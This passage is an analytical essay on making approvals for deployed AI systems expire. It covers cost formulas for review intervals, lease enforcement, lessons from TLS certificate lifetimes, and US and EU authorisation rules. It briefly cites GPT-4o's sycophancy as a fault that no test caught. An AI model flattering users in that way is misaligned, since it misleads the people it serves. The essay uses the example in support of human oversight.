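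The record should also state what to do when the approval's conditions fail, so that nobody has to look for a separate plan. For example, *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification* (2026) proposes a certificate for automated assessments that includes a prescribed action, such as deferring to someone else or falling back, when the evidence no longer supports a prediction.

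### How long an approval should last

Frequent reviews cost more, but infrequent ones leave faults running for longer. A simple formula balances the two. Let c be the cost of one review, λ the number of hidden faults that arise per year, h the harm an unnoticed fault does per year, and T the number of years between reviews.

Reviews cost c/T a year. A fault is equally likely to begin at any time between two reviews, so on average it lasts T/2 before the next review finds it and does hT/2 of harm. With λ faults a year, the total yearly cost is

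c/T + λhT/2

The cost is lowest where its slope, −c/T² + λh/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2c / λh)

Suppose a review costs $4,000, a hidden fault arises every two years on average (λ = 0.5), and a fault does harm at a rate of $200,000 a year. Then T = √(8,000 / 100,000) = 0.283 years, or about 103 days. At that interval, the operator spends about $14,100 a year on reviews and loses the same amount to faults.

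People can also forget to renew an approval. If 2% of renewals lapse by accident and each lapse costs $100,000, that adds $2,000 to the expected cost of every renewal. Replacing c with $6,000 gives an interval of 0.346 years, or about 126 days, which is the 18 weeks in the shop's approval. The total cost is then about $34,600 a year.

The interval doesn't have to be exact. At either 90 or 180 days, the yearly cost would be about 6% higher than at the best interval. Monthly reviews would cost about $76,000 a year and annual ones $56,000. If the true harm were four times the estimate, the best interval would be half as long, but keeping the original interval would cost only 25% more than necessary.

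The formula rests on several assumptions:

- Faults arise at a steady rate and rarely overlap.
- Only a review finds them. Faults that monitoring or customers would reveal sooner should not count towards λ.
- Harm builds up evenly, instead of growing as a fault spreads.
- A review finds every fault and takes no time.

The last assumption is the least realistic. If a review finds a fault with probability q, the fault lasts T(1/q − 1/2) on average. When q is one half, that is 1.5T, three times as long as before. With the risk of lapses included, the best interval falls to 73 days and the yearly cost rises to $60,000. For the same yearly cost, the operator could instead hold reviews every 219 days that cost $16,000 each and find every fault. An operator whose reviews miss many faults should therefore consider paying for better reviews before scheduling more.

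The assumption that faults occur at a steady rate is also doubtful, since they tend to follow changes. The events in the approval record cover the changes the operator knows about. The operator could also approve a new configuration for four weeks at first, then for longer if it does well.

*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) uses a different model, in which an agent's certified robustness score shrinks with time. After t years the score is multiplied by e^(−kt), where k is the decay rate. If k is 0.5 and a task requires a score of 0.80, an agent that scored 0.90 in its test would qualify for 86 days, and one that scored 0.95 for 125 days. An advantage of this model is that an agent with a bigger safety margin can go longer without a new test. But the paper justifies the curve by analogy with the way accuracy falls when text is compressed, so k would be a guess. The paper also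 describes the decay as slow at first and then accelerating, but an exponential decay curve falls fastest at the start.

The same paper adds random spot checks, which become more likely the longer an agent has gone without one. These are worth copying because a team can't tidy up its system just before a check it doesn't know is coming, as it could before a scheduled review.

### Enforcing the end date

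The machines running the AI system must be able to check whether its approval is still valid. A central registry can give each machine a lease, which is permission to run the system for one hour, and renew it automatically every 20 minutes for as long as the approval is valid. A registry failure of less than 40 minutes then does no harm, whereas if the machines had to check the registry before every request, any failure would immediately stop everything. If a machine receives no renewal for an hour, it fails closed, which here means switching to the fallback target.

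*Nexus* (2026), which describes software for connecting agents to services, tests this arrangement on a much shorter timescale. Each route to a service had a five-second lease. Routes renewed every two seconds were available in all 240 checks, and routes that the system stopped renewing disappeared after 5.0 to 5.3 seconds. According to the paper, renewal is not enough if the software has lost the original registration, which then has to be created again. An approval registry could lose its records too, so the operator should keep signed copies elsewhere to restore from.

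With a one-hour lease, a machine that misses a withdrawal could run the faulty configuration for up to an hour. The registry should therefore also send withdrawals directly, so that the lease matters only when the message doesn't arrive. Where reverting would be harmful, as in a hospital, a 24-hour lease would keep the service from reverting during longer registry failures, but a machine that misses a withdrawal could then run the faulty configuration for up to 24 hours.

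Leases depend on clocks. Gray and Cheriton explain that errors are dangerous when the server's clock runs fast or the holder's runs slow, because the holder may keep using a right after it has expired by the server's clock. The opposite errors only create extra traffic in their system, but in an AI service, a machine whose clock runs fast may drop an approved configuration early and cause an outage.

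Gray and Cheriton mention one remedy, sending the length of the lease instead of its end time. The two clocks then don't have to show the same time, as long as neither runs much too fast or too slow. The holder also subtracts the time the message took to arrive and an allowance for clock error. If the delay is 3 seconds and the allowance is a minute, a one-hour lease lasts 58 minutes and 57 seconds.

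An error of a minute doesn't matter for an approval that lasts months, but a wrong date or time zone does. Juniper's routers, for example, interpret the time of a scheduled change according to their own clock and time zone. If an engineer in Sydney enters 5 pm, meaning local time, on a router set to UTC, the change will happen 10 or 11 hours late. The approval should state its time zone, and each machine should compare its clock with a second source. If the two differ by more than the allowance, the machine should alert someone before it acts on the date.

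### Forgotten renewals

Even experts forget to confirm changes. On NANOG, a mailing list for network operators, one engineer described keeping an egg timer next to the keyboard when using "commit confirmed", because without it "I *will* forget". The engineer complained that the router beeps after it has undone the changes instead of a minute before. DeLong (2022), in *junos config commit question*, replied that the changes are at least easy to recover, because the router saves them as an earlier configuration that one command can restore.

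An AI approval needs both the early warning and the easy recovery. Entra sends its optional reminders halfway through the review period, even to reviewers who have finished. People soon learn to ignore messages that don't apply to them, so the shop's warnings should stop once someone has renewed. Giving the job to more than one person also helps. If the owner and the deputy each forget one renewal in seven, and do so independently, both forget about 2% of the time. But the same event, such as a conference they both attend, could make them both miss a renewal, so the last warning goes to whoever is on call.

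The grace period is the cheapest protection. With the figures above, a hidden fault has about a 16% chance of having begun by the time a 126-day approval runs out. A fault does about $550 of harm a day, so a week's grace would cost about $600 in expected harm, even with no restrictions on the agent. Only 2% of renewals lapse, so the average cost is about $12 per renewal. If the extra week prevented half of the accidental lapses, it would save $1,000 per renewal. For a system whose faults can kill people, the expected harm could be far greater, and the restrictions would have to be much tighter.

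People may come to treat the end of the grace period as the real deadline, so the operator should allow only one grace period per approval and report its use to someone senior.

A good fallback target also reduces the cost of forgetting to renew an approval. If an accidental lapse moved customers to a well-tested older version and cost $5,000 instead of $100,000, the risk of a lapse would add only $100 to the expected cost of each renewal. More frequent reviews would then be worthwhile, with the best interval falling from 126 days to about 105.

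### Many approvals ending at once

If a company approves 36 AI systems in the same week, all 36 approvals will expire in the same week too, and reviewers will have too little time for each one. If the work of several systems then reverts to the same staff, they will be overwhelmed. Spreading the expiry dates over 18 weeks would mean only two reviews a week.

Gray and Cheriton recommend renewing all of a computer's leases together, because one message can cover many files. Reviewers can similarly save work by testing a model once and using the results for every system that relies on it. But the systems' approvals should have separate end dates, and each system still needs evidence about its own use.

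Staggered expiry dates don't help if one event ends many approvals, as when a provider replaces a model that 20 systems share. Administrative changes can have a similar effect. If a DataRobot administrator deletes an approval policy, the platform shows a warning, then applies the policy's automatic action to every deployment waiting for approval. Microsoft warns Entra administrators that with certain settings, everyone could lose access to a resource if reviewers don't respond.

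The operator should therefore limit how many systems can revert to human-only operation on the same day. Once the program reaches the limit, it should alert a manager and keep the remaining systems in their restricted grace mode, starting with those that could do the least harm. The limit shouldn't apply to a system whose approval was withdrawn because of a known fault. Before anyone changes an expiry rule, the screen should list every system the change would affect.

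### Renewals that nobody thinks about

The easiest way to avoid a lapse is to write a script that renews every approval, but that defeats the purpose of having them expire. Gray and Cheriton describe a mild version of this problem, in which a computer that renews its leases in advance keeps renewing them when nobody is using the files, and may delay others who want to change them. An AI system with automatic renewal could similarly stay approved for years after its owner had left the company.

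A script that renews only when the tests pass is better, but it can't find a fault that no test covers, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy. Automating the one-hour leases and the collection of evidence is fine, but a person should renew the approval itself and give a reason, which Entra administrators can require of their reviewers.

A person can also renew an approval without thinking. Tallam wants every long-lasting permission to be a series of short ones, with each renewal visible in the audit log. An auditor could then see, for example, that one manager had renewed 15 approvals in four minutes. The operator can also occasionally put a few known wrong answers into the sample that reviewers check. If a reviewer approves the sample without noticing them, the renewal shouldn't count, and someone else should review it before the approval expires.

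## Why approvals should lapse, and what the record of expiry rules shows

Approval expiry takes up reviewers' time and sometimes removes a system that was working well. The argument for accepting these costs has four steps:

1. The evidence behind an approval becomes less reliable as the model, its data and its uses change.
2. Withdrawing an approval requires someone to notice a problem and act on it, and often nobody does.
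3. If the approval expires instead, neglect leads to the fallback target, which is safer than a system nobody has checked.
4. An end date moves the burden of proof. Whoever wants to keep the system must show that it still works, whereas before, its critics had to show that it didn't.

The second step has the best evidence, most of it from web security. The other three hold only under certain conditions.

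### When evidence goes out of date

Age alone doesn't make evidence worse. Under DO-330, for example, a standard for the software tools that engineers use to certify aircraft software, a tool needs no new qualification if its version, requirements and environment haven't changed. If only the environment has changed, the applicant must show that the new one is equivalent, or the qualification no longer counts. If the tool itself has changed, the applicant must qualify it again, although an analysis of the change can limit the work to the affected parts.

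By this reasoning, an AI approval should end when something relevant changes, and a calendar date is a crude substitute. But an operator often can't tell whether anything has changed, for example when a provider replaces a model without notice or attackers find a new jailbreak.

*Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) therefore proposes that each document governing an AI system, such as its system prompt, should list the events that end its validity, set an interval after which someone must check it even if none of them has happened, and name the person responsible. Zietsman found no current AI governance rule that requires this, so such documents stay valid indefinitely by default.

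Time in service can also strengthen the evidence, because a system's record grows as it handles more cases. But the record helps only if someone has been looking for the failures that matter. OpenAI, for example, had plenty of data on GPT-4o but had not measured sycophancy.

### When reverting is the safer default

The third step depends on the fallback target. If the shop's 126-day approval ran out and the system ran unchecked for another year, the expected harm would be about $68,000, based on the figures used to set that interval. A lapse to a poor fallback would cost $100,000, so leaving the system running would be cheaper unless the neglect lasted more than about 16 months. With a well-tested fallback, a lapse costs $5,000, and reverting is cheaper if the neglect would have lasted more than seven weeks. An operator without a good fallback should build one before setting end dates.

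The burden of proof can also be too heavy. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates that it takes 299 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that a failure rate is below 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000. If each test takes three minutes to check, each renewal under the stricter limit takes about 150 hours. Staff who have to do that every quarter will probably look for shortcuts, so the operator should choose a standard they have time to apply properly.

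### Why web security relies on expiry

A TLS certificate is a digital document that lets a browser confirm it has reached the real website. A certificate authority issues it after checking that the applicant controls the site's domain name. Browsers reject the certificate after its end date, and the authority can revoke it earlier. Web certificates offer the closest comparison between expiry and revocation because both apply to the same certificates.

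Revocation rarely happens. *Zombies in Alternate Realities* (2026) examines 675,000 certificates that remained valid after their domain registrations ended, which could let a former owner impersonate the new one. Certificate authorities revoked only 4.3% of them, and most of the rest lasted close to their full 90 days. Each revocation typically removed 82 days of risk, but averaged over all the certificates, that is only about 3.5 days each. Halving the maximum lifetime would remove about 45 days each, and authorities would have to revoke more than half of the certificates to match that.

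The revocation rate is low partly because nobody involved has much incentive to act. Many companies let a hosting platform obtain and hold their certificate. According to *Managed TLS Under Migration* (2025), the old platform typically doesn't revoke the certificate when a company moves elsewhere. The old platform can then still pass as the company's site until the certificate expires. Even if a certificate is revoked, programs may still accept it, because many don't reliably check for revocation. The expiry date is therefore the effective limit of trust, according to APNIC's *Certificate lifetimes are getting shorter and that's a good thing* (2025).

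Since its first rules, the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, has required authorities to revoke certain certificates within 24 hours. The Forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) concedes that this doesn't consistently happen, even for certificates that clearly qualify, but calls validity periods "incredibly reliable". A browser needs only a clock to enforce an end date, whereas revocation depends on the authority, the status service and the browser all working correctly.

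Short expiry periods give AI approvals the same protection, but when someone has found a fault, withdrawing the approval is still much faster than waiting for it to expire, so an operator needs both.

### The move to 47-day certificates

TLS certificates once lasted nine or ten years. Helme's *Cryptographic agility part 1 server certificates* reports that the industry cut the maximum to five years in 2012, 39 months in 2015 and 825 days in 2018. The maximum fell to 398 days in 2020 and to 200 days on 15 March 2026. DigiCert's *TLS/SSL certificate validity* lists the remaining cuts, to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029.

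The forum's main reason for shorter lifetimes is that a certificate records what was true when the authority issued it, and that record becomes less likely to be true over time. The argument for letting approvals expire starts from the same point. Shorter lifetimes also limit the damage from certificates that an authority should never have issued, and make it easier to replace a type of encryption that turns out to be weak.

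The forum is also cutting how long authorities can reuse an earlier check of who controls a domain, from 398 days to 10. Otherwise, an authority could issue a new certificate every 47 days based on a year-old check. An AI operator needs a similar limit on the age of test results, because renewing an approval with last year's results adds no new information.

Shorter certificate lifetimes should reduce the risk considerably. Ma, Faulkenberry and colleagues (2023), in *Stale TLS Certificates*, estimated that lowering the limit from 398 days to 90 would reduce outsiders' access to valid keys by 75%, nearly in proportion to the 77% cut in lifetime. But the total risk also depends on how many stale certificates people create. The Internet Society notes that their number has multiplied since 2017, even though the maximum lifetime has fallen twice.

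It is too early to say whether the 2026 cut in maximum certificate lifetime, from 398 days to 200, caused more outages. The best recent figures come from *Certificate Management at 47-day Speed* (2026), a survey of 1,001 IT and security decision-makers by DigiCert, which sells certificates and software for renewing them. In the survey, 34% reported an outage from an expired certificate, a level DigiCert describes as relatively stable. But it was conducted in May, and the first certificates issued for the full 200 days didn't expire until about 1 October. Some 398-day certificates issued just before the change will last until April 2027.

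Surveys also disagree widely about how common these outages are. *The Human-Machine Identity Blur* (2025) reports that 72% of organisations had certificate-related outages of any kind in a year, more than twice DigiCert's figure.

In DigiCert's survey, 70% of respondents were preparing for shorter certificate lifetimes, and 22% knew about the change but had not started. The most common obstacle to automation, named by 25%, was old systems that don't support it. *Assessing SSL/TLS Certificate Centralization* (2025) found that over a third of an earlier sample of 214,282 certificates were still long-term. That fits the survey, since many of those certificates were probably on systems that couldn't renew automatically.

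Automation matters because the number of renewals is rising quickly. Suppose a company has 1,000 certificates and its staff forget 1% of renewals. With 398-day certificates, they would have about 917 renewals a year and forget about nine. With 47-day certificates, they would have almost 7,800 and forget about 78. To keep the number forgotten at nine, the company would have to cut its failure rate to about 0.12%, which is realistic with automated renewal but not with manual tracking in a spreadsheet.

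AI approvals can't be shortened to 47 days as easily as certificates, because a program can check who controls a domain, but judging whether a refund agent still treats customers properly takes a person. At the $4,000 per review assumed for the shop, a 47-day cycle would cost about $31,000 a year for each system. Expiry also has different effects: an AI system can switch to another working configuration when its approval expires, while a website with an expired certificate has no fallback, so visitors see a warning or an error.

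### What government rules do at the end date

US federal agencies need an authorisation to operate for their information systems, including those that use AI. To grant one, a senior official reviews the evidence about a system's security and privacy and formally accepts the remaining risk. Under *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, the authorisation normally has a termination date, after which the agency needs a new one. If the official refuses to authorise a system that is already running, the agency must halt all of the system's activity.

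One exception that matters for AI is the "authorization to use", which an agency can issue when it uses another organisation's cloud service. It needs no termination date and lasts as long as the agency accepts the risk and the provider's own authorisation meets the requirements. An agency could therefore have open-ended permission to use a hosted chatbot.

The other exception is ongoing authorisation, which replaces the end date with continuous monitoring. The system must first pass a complete review, and the monitoring must be rigorous and frequent enough. The official then issues a new decision stating that the old date no longer applies, but must still reconsider the risk at set intervals or after specified events. NIST adds that failure to maintain the monitoring may be grounds for withdrawing the authorisation. Withdrawal has the same weakness here as before, because someone has to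 notice that the monitoring has stopped.

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies, set a different kind of deadline. It gave agencies a year to apply minimum practices, such as testing before deployment, impact assessments and fail-safes, to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies had to safely stop using any high-impact system that didn't comply. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement if meeting it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, but the rule has no provision for ending a waiver that isn't recertified.

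FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports how agencies responded to the 3 April 2026 deadline. The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. The Department of Veterans Affairs retired four high-impact uses or moved them back to an earlier stage, and the State Department retired one. The Environmental Protection Agency reclassified a records system as not high-impact, and the Department of Energy did the same for two Copilot tools, which exempted all three. Five departments, including Justice and Homeland Security, had posted no update.

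Some of the reclassifications may have been correct, since a tool for managing records might not affect anyone's rights. But the results show a weakness in the fourth step of the argument, because a deadline puts the burden of proof on the operator only if the operator can't decide whether the rule applies. Any change of category should need approval from someone outside the team, especially if it is made shortly before a deadline.

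Article 44 of the EU AI Act sets a maximum term for the certificates that independent testing bodies issue for some high-risk systems. The maximum is five years for AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, and four years for uses on the Act's list, such as identifying people from their faces. The provider can apply for an extension, which requires a new assessment. A testing body can also suspend or withdraw a certificate early if the system no longer complies and the provider doesn't correct it in time.

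Most uses on the list, such as sorting job applicants, need no such certificate, because providers assess those systems themselves. A substantial modification requires a new assessment even if the certificate is still valid, so the expiry date mainly ensures that systems are reassessed when the outside world changes. Four years is a long time between those assessments, since attack methods can change within months. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A four-year certificate issued when the duties for listed uses begin could therefore run until December 2031.

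| Rule | Time limit | What happens at the end |
|---|---|---|
| US authorisation to operate | Set by the official | The agency needs a new authorisation |
| US authorisation to use a cloud service | None required | It continues while the agency accepts the risk |
| OMB rule on high-impact AI | One deadline, April 2026 | The agency must safely stop systems that don't comply |
| OMB waiver | Yearly certification | Unclear if nobody certifies it |
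| EU AI Act certificate | Four or five years | The provider needs a new assessment to extend it |
| Web certificate | 200 days, falling to 47 | Browsers reject it |

Only the web certificate ends without anyone having to act. The government rules change what an agency or company is allowed to do, but they rely on people to follow them. None of them requires the operator to have a replacement ready.

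### Two proposals from 2026

Srivastava's R-BED would give every deployed system a dated authorisation record with a named authoriser. Its first rule is "An expired authorization is no authorization." A renewal counts as a new authorisation with its own record. An approval can't outlast the evidence it depends on, so if a crucial test result is valid for only 60 more days, the approval can last at most 60 days.

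Srivastava suggests maximum approval terms that depend on the possible harm and the strength of the safeguards, though the figures are not based on data. The limit is 90 days if serious harm is possible and the safeguards, the evidence or the detection of problems are weak. It is 180 days for serious risks with proven safeguards and 365 days for most lesser risks.

R-BED also limits how much evidence a change invalidates. Each piece of evidence lists the components it depends on and how strongly, and the table gives the default consequences when a component changes.

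| How much the evidence depends on the component | Patch | Minor change | Major change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critically | Review | Retest | Invalid |
| Moderately | No effect | Review | Retest |
| Slightly | No effect | No effect | Review |

Srivastava applies these defaults to an invented refund agent with four pieces of evidence and four separate changes. If every change invalidated all the evidence, staff would redo 16 tests. Under R-BED they would run four tests and do two shorter reviews. This is only an illustration, since Srivastava chose the dependencies to match an earlier table of results. The rules also don't add up small changes, so ten patches in a row could each have "no effect" while together changing the system a great deal. R-BED's end dates guard against neglect, but when a change invalidates evidence, the register only flags that a decision is needed, and a person still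 has to act.

In the same example, testers try to force through 25 forbidden refunds, and the agent completes none. The true failure rate could still be as high as 13.7%, above the 10% limit Srivastava set before the test. After 60 attempts without a failure, the upper bound falls to 6%, which meets the limit. Another claim remains unproven because there is no evidence from real use, so the agent gets a 30-day trial on 5% of requests. Srivastava says nobody has tested whether R-BED improves decisions.

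Under Saparning's proposal, a system would receive scores for risk, alignment, effects on third parties, control and auditability. It would get a machine-readable licence only if its lowest score reached a threshold, so a very good score for auditability couldn't make up for poor control. This rule works only if a high risk score means low risk, but Saparning defines the score the other way round.

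Saparning criticises the EU's assessments as occasional and based on documents, and calls for authorities to publish suspensions and withdrawals so that everyone sees the same current status. The history of web certificates suggests that publishing the status won't be enough, because many programs won't check it. The licences would also need short validity periods.

### Rubber stamps and tired reviewers

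Critics of expiring approvals expect reviewers to renew whatever they are given. People often complain of this at companies that periodically review staff access, but careful measurements of how often it happens are hard to find.

Lawmakers have more experience with end dates, and their record is mixed. In 2001 the US Congress set 16 sections of the USA PATRIOT Act, a surveillance law, to expire in 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, which supports critics of end dates, and it extended the other two several times. But in 2015 an approaching end date helped push Congress to end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records, so an end date can still be useful after years of easy renewals.

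There are some signs that the OMB deadline led to approvals that were only on paper. NASA told FedScoop that its one high-impact system had proper safeguards, but its own inventory listed the monitoring as unfinished and the independent review as incomplete. Anyone could see the discrepancy because agencies had to publish the status of each requirement. A company could make such discrepancies visible internally by showing staff outside the team every renewal and any evidence it lacks.

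Even a careless renewal requires someone to be there. If a system's owner has left and nobody has taken over, nobody will click "renew" and the approval lapses. Renewing a web certificate takes more than a click, because the applicant must eventually prove again that they control the domain. Renewing an AI approval should also require something that a careless reviewer can't fake, such as a timed switch to the fallback target or the planted errors described earlier. R-BED similarly gives no credit to human oversight until someone has measured how many planted errors the reviewers catch.

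Fatigue is a good reason to have fewer and better reviews. It also makes R-BED's partial invalidation attractive, if maintaining the dependency lists doesn't take more work than it saves. Srivastava acknowledges that nobody knows how much work that would be.

### Lapses and delay

A deadline can arrive when nobody is available to meet it. In April 2026, a partial government shutdown had limited the Department of Homeland Security's work for more than 50 days. The department's high-impact systems include Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to identify people from photographs. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that the shutdown was no excuse, because the department had known about the deadline for a year. His criticism is fair, but it wouldn't have helped anyone who depended on an essential service that lapsed.

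The usual remedy is an exception, but exceptions can undermine the rule. Biometric Update's *Federal departments, agencies issue plans to implement OMB AI policy* reports that an earlier OMB policy had a deadline of 1 December 2024 but let agencies ask for extensions. So agencies had been working on similar requirements for two years when some missed the 2026 deadline. R-BED makes every exception expire too. An exception that restricts the system, like the shop's grace period, gives people a reason to finish the review.

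End dates also give power to anyone who can delay a renewal. In March 2020 the House and the Senate couldn't agree on how to renew the remaining PATRIOT Act powers, so they lapsed. Investigations already under way could still use them. In a company, a reviewer who dislikes an AI system could stop it without giving a reason, by not answering the renewal request.

When approvals expire, reviewers can stop a system by delaying its renewal, whereas without an end date the operator can keep it running for as long as a dispute about it lasts. Giving reviewers this power is reasonable when the system could seriously harm people outside the company, who have no say in the dispute, but less so when shutting it down would harm them more. A company can limit abuse of this power by requiring written reasons for a refusal and passing the decision to a named deputy if a reviewer hasn't answered within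 a week.

Whoever enforces the end date also has power over it. Ristić (2025), in *Certificate lifetimes to shrink to just forty-seven days*, recalls that in 2020 certificate authorities refused to accept shorter lifetimes voluntarily. Apple imposed the 398-day limit anyway, and the authorities had to comply because so many people use its products. The 2025 cut went to a vote, with 25 authorities in favour, none opposed and five abstaining. Its phased schedule gave companies almost four years to prepare for the 47-day limit and lets the forum change course if problems appear. An operator introducing expiry for AI systems could also phase it in, starting with yearly approvals and shortening them as it learns how many lapse by accident.

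### Choosing between expiry, monitoring and event-based review

Continuous monitoring is better than expiry at catching any fault it can measure, because it can respond within minutes. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose a version for robots. Each permission covers one robot, one kind of task and one site. If the robot's record falls below set standards, the permission is suspended automatically and drops one level of autonomy. A minor injury or a near miss also suspends it, and a serious injury ends it.

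Monitoring needs enough data, though. In one of Eide and Holt's examples, a robot earns the permission by working at least 400 supervised hours with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in 400 hours. A robot that really needs help twice as often as the standard allows would still have about a 41% chance of passing. Eide and Holt describe the thresholds as proposals that need testing.

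Event-based review suits changes that the operator makes or learns about, because it focuses effort where the risk is, but it fails when nobody reports the event. Expiry is the slowest of these methods, but it still works when monitoring doesn't test for the problem, the provider has said nothing and the owner has left.

| Situation | Main method | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent outputs and a fault that a program can measure | Monitoring | It can respond within minutes |
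| The operator changes a prompt, tool or permission | Event-based review | The operator knows what to test |
| A provider controls the model | Expiry, with daily test inputs | The provider may not announce changes |
| Rare but severe failures | Expiry, with deliberate tests | Normal use produces too little data |
| Stable system with little potential for harm | Event-based review, with a yearly end date | Frequent reviews would cost more than they save |
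| Essential service with no good fallback | Monitoring, with a restricted mode at the end date | A full lapse could do more harm than the fault |

These methods work better together. NIST's ongoing authorisation depends on someone noticing when the monitoring has failed. Making the permission depend on recent results could remove that weakness. For example, a monitoring program could renew a system's permission each day, but only after receiving a complete set of results, and the permission would end after three days without one. A person would still have to renew the whole arrangement by a fixed date.
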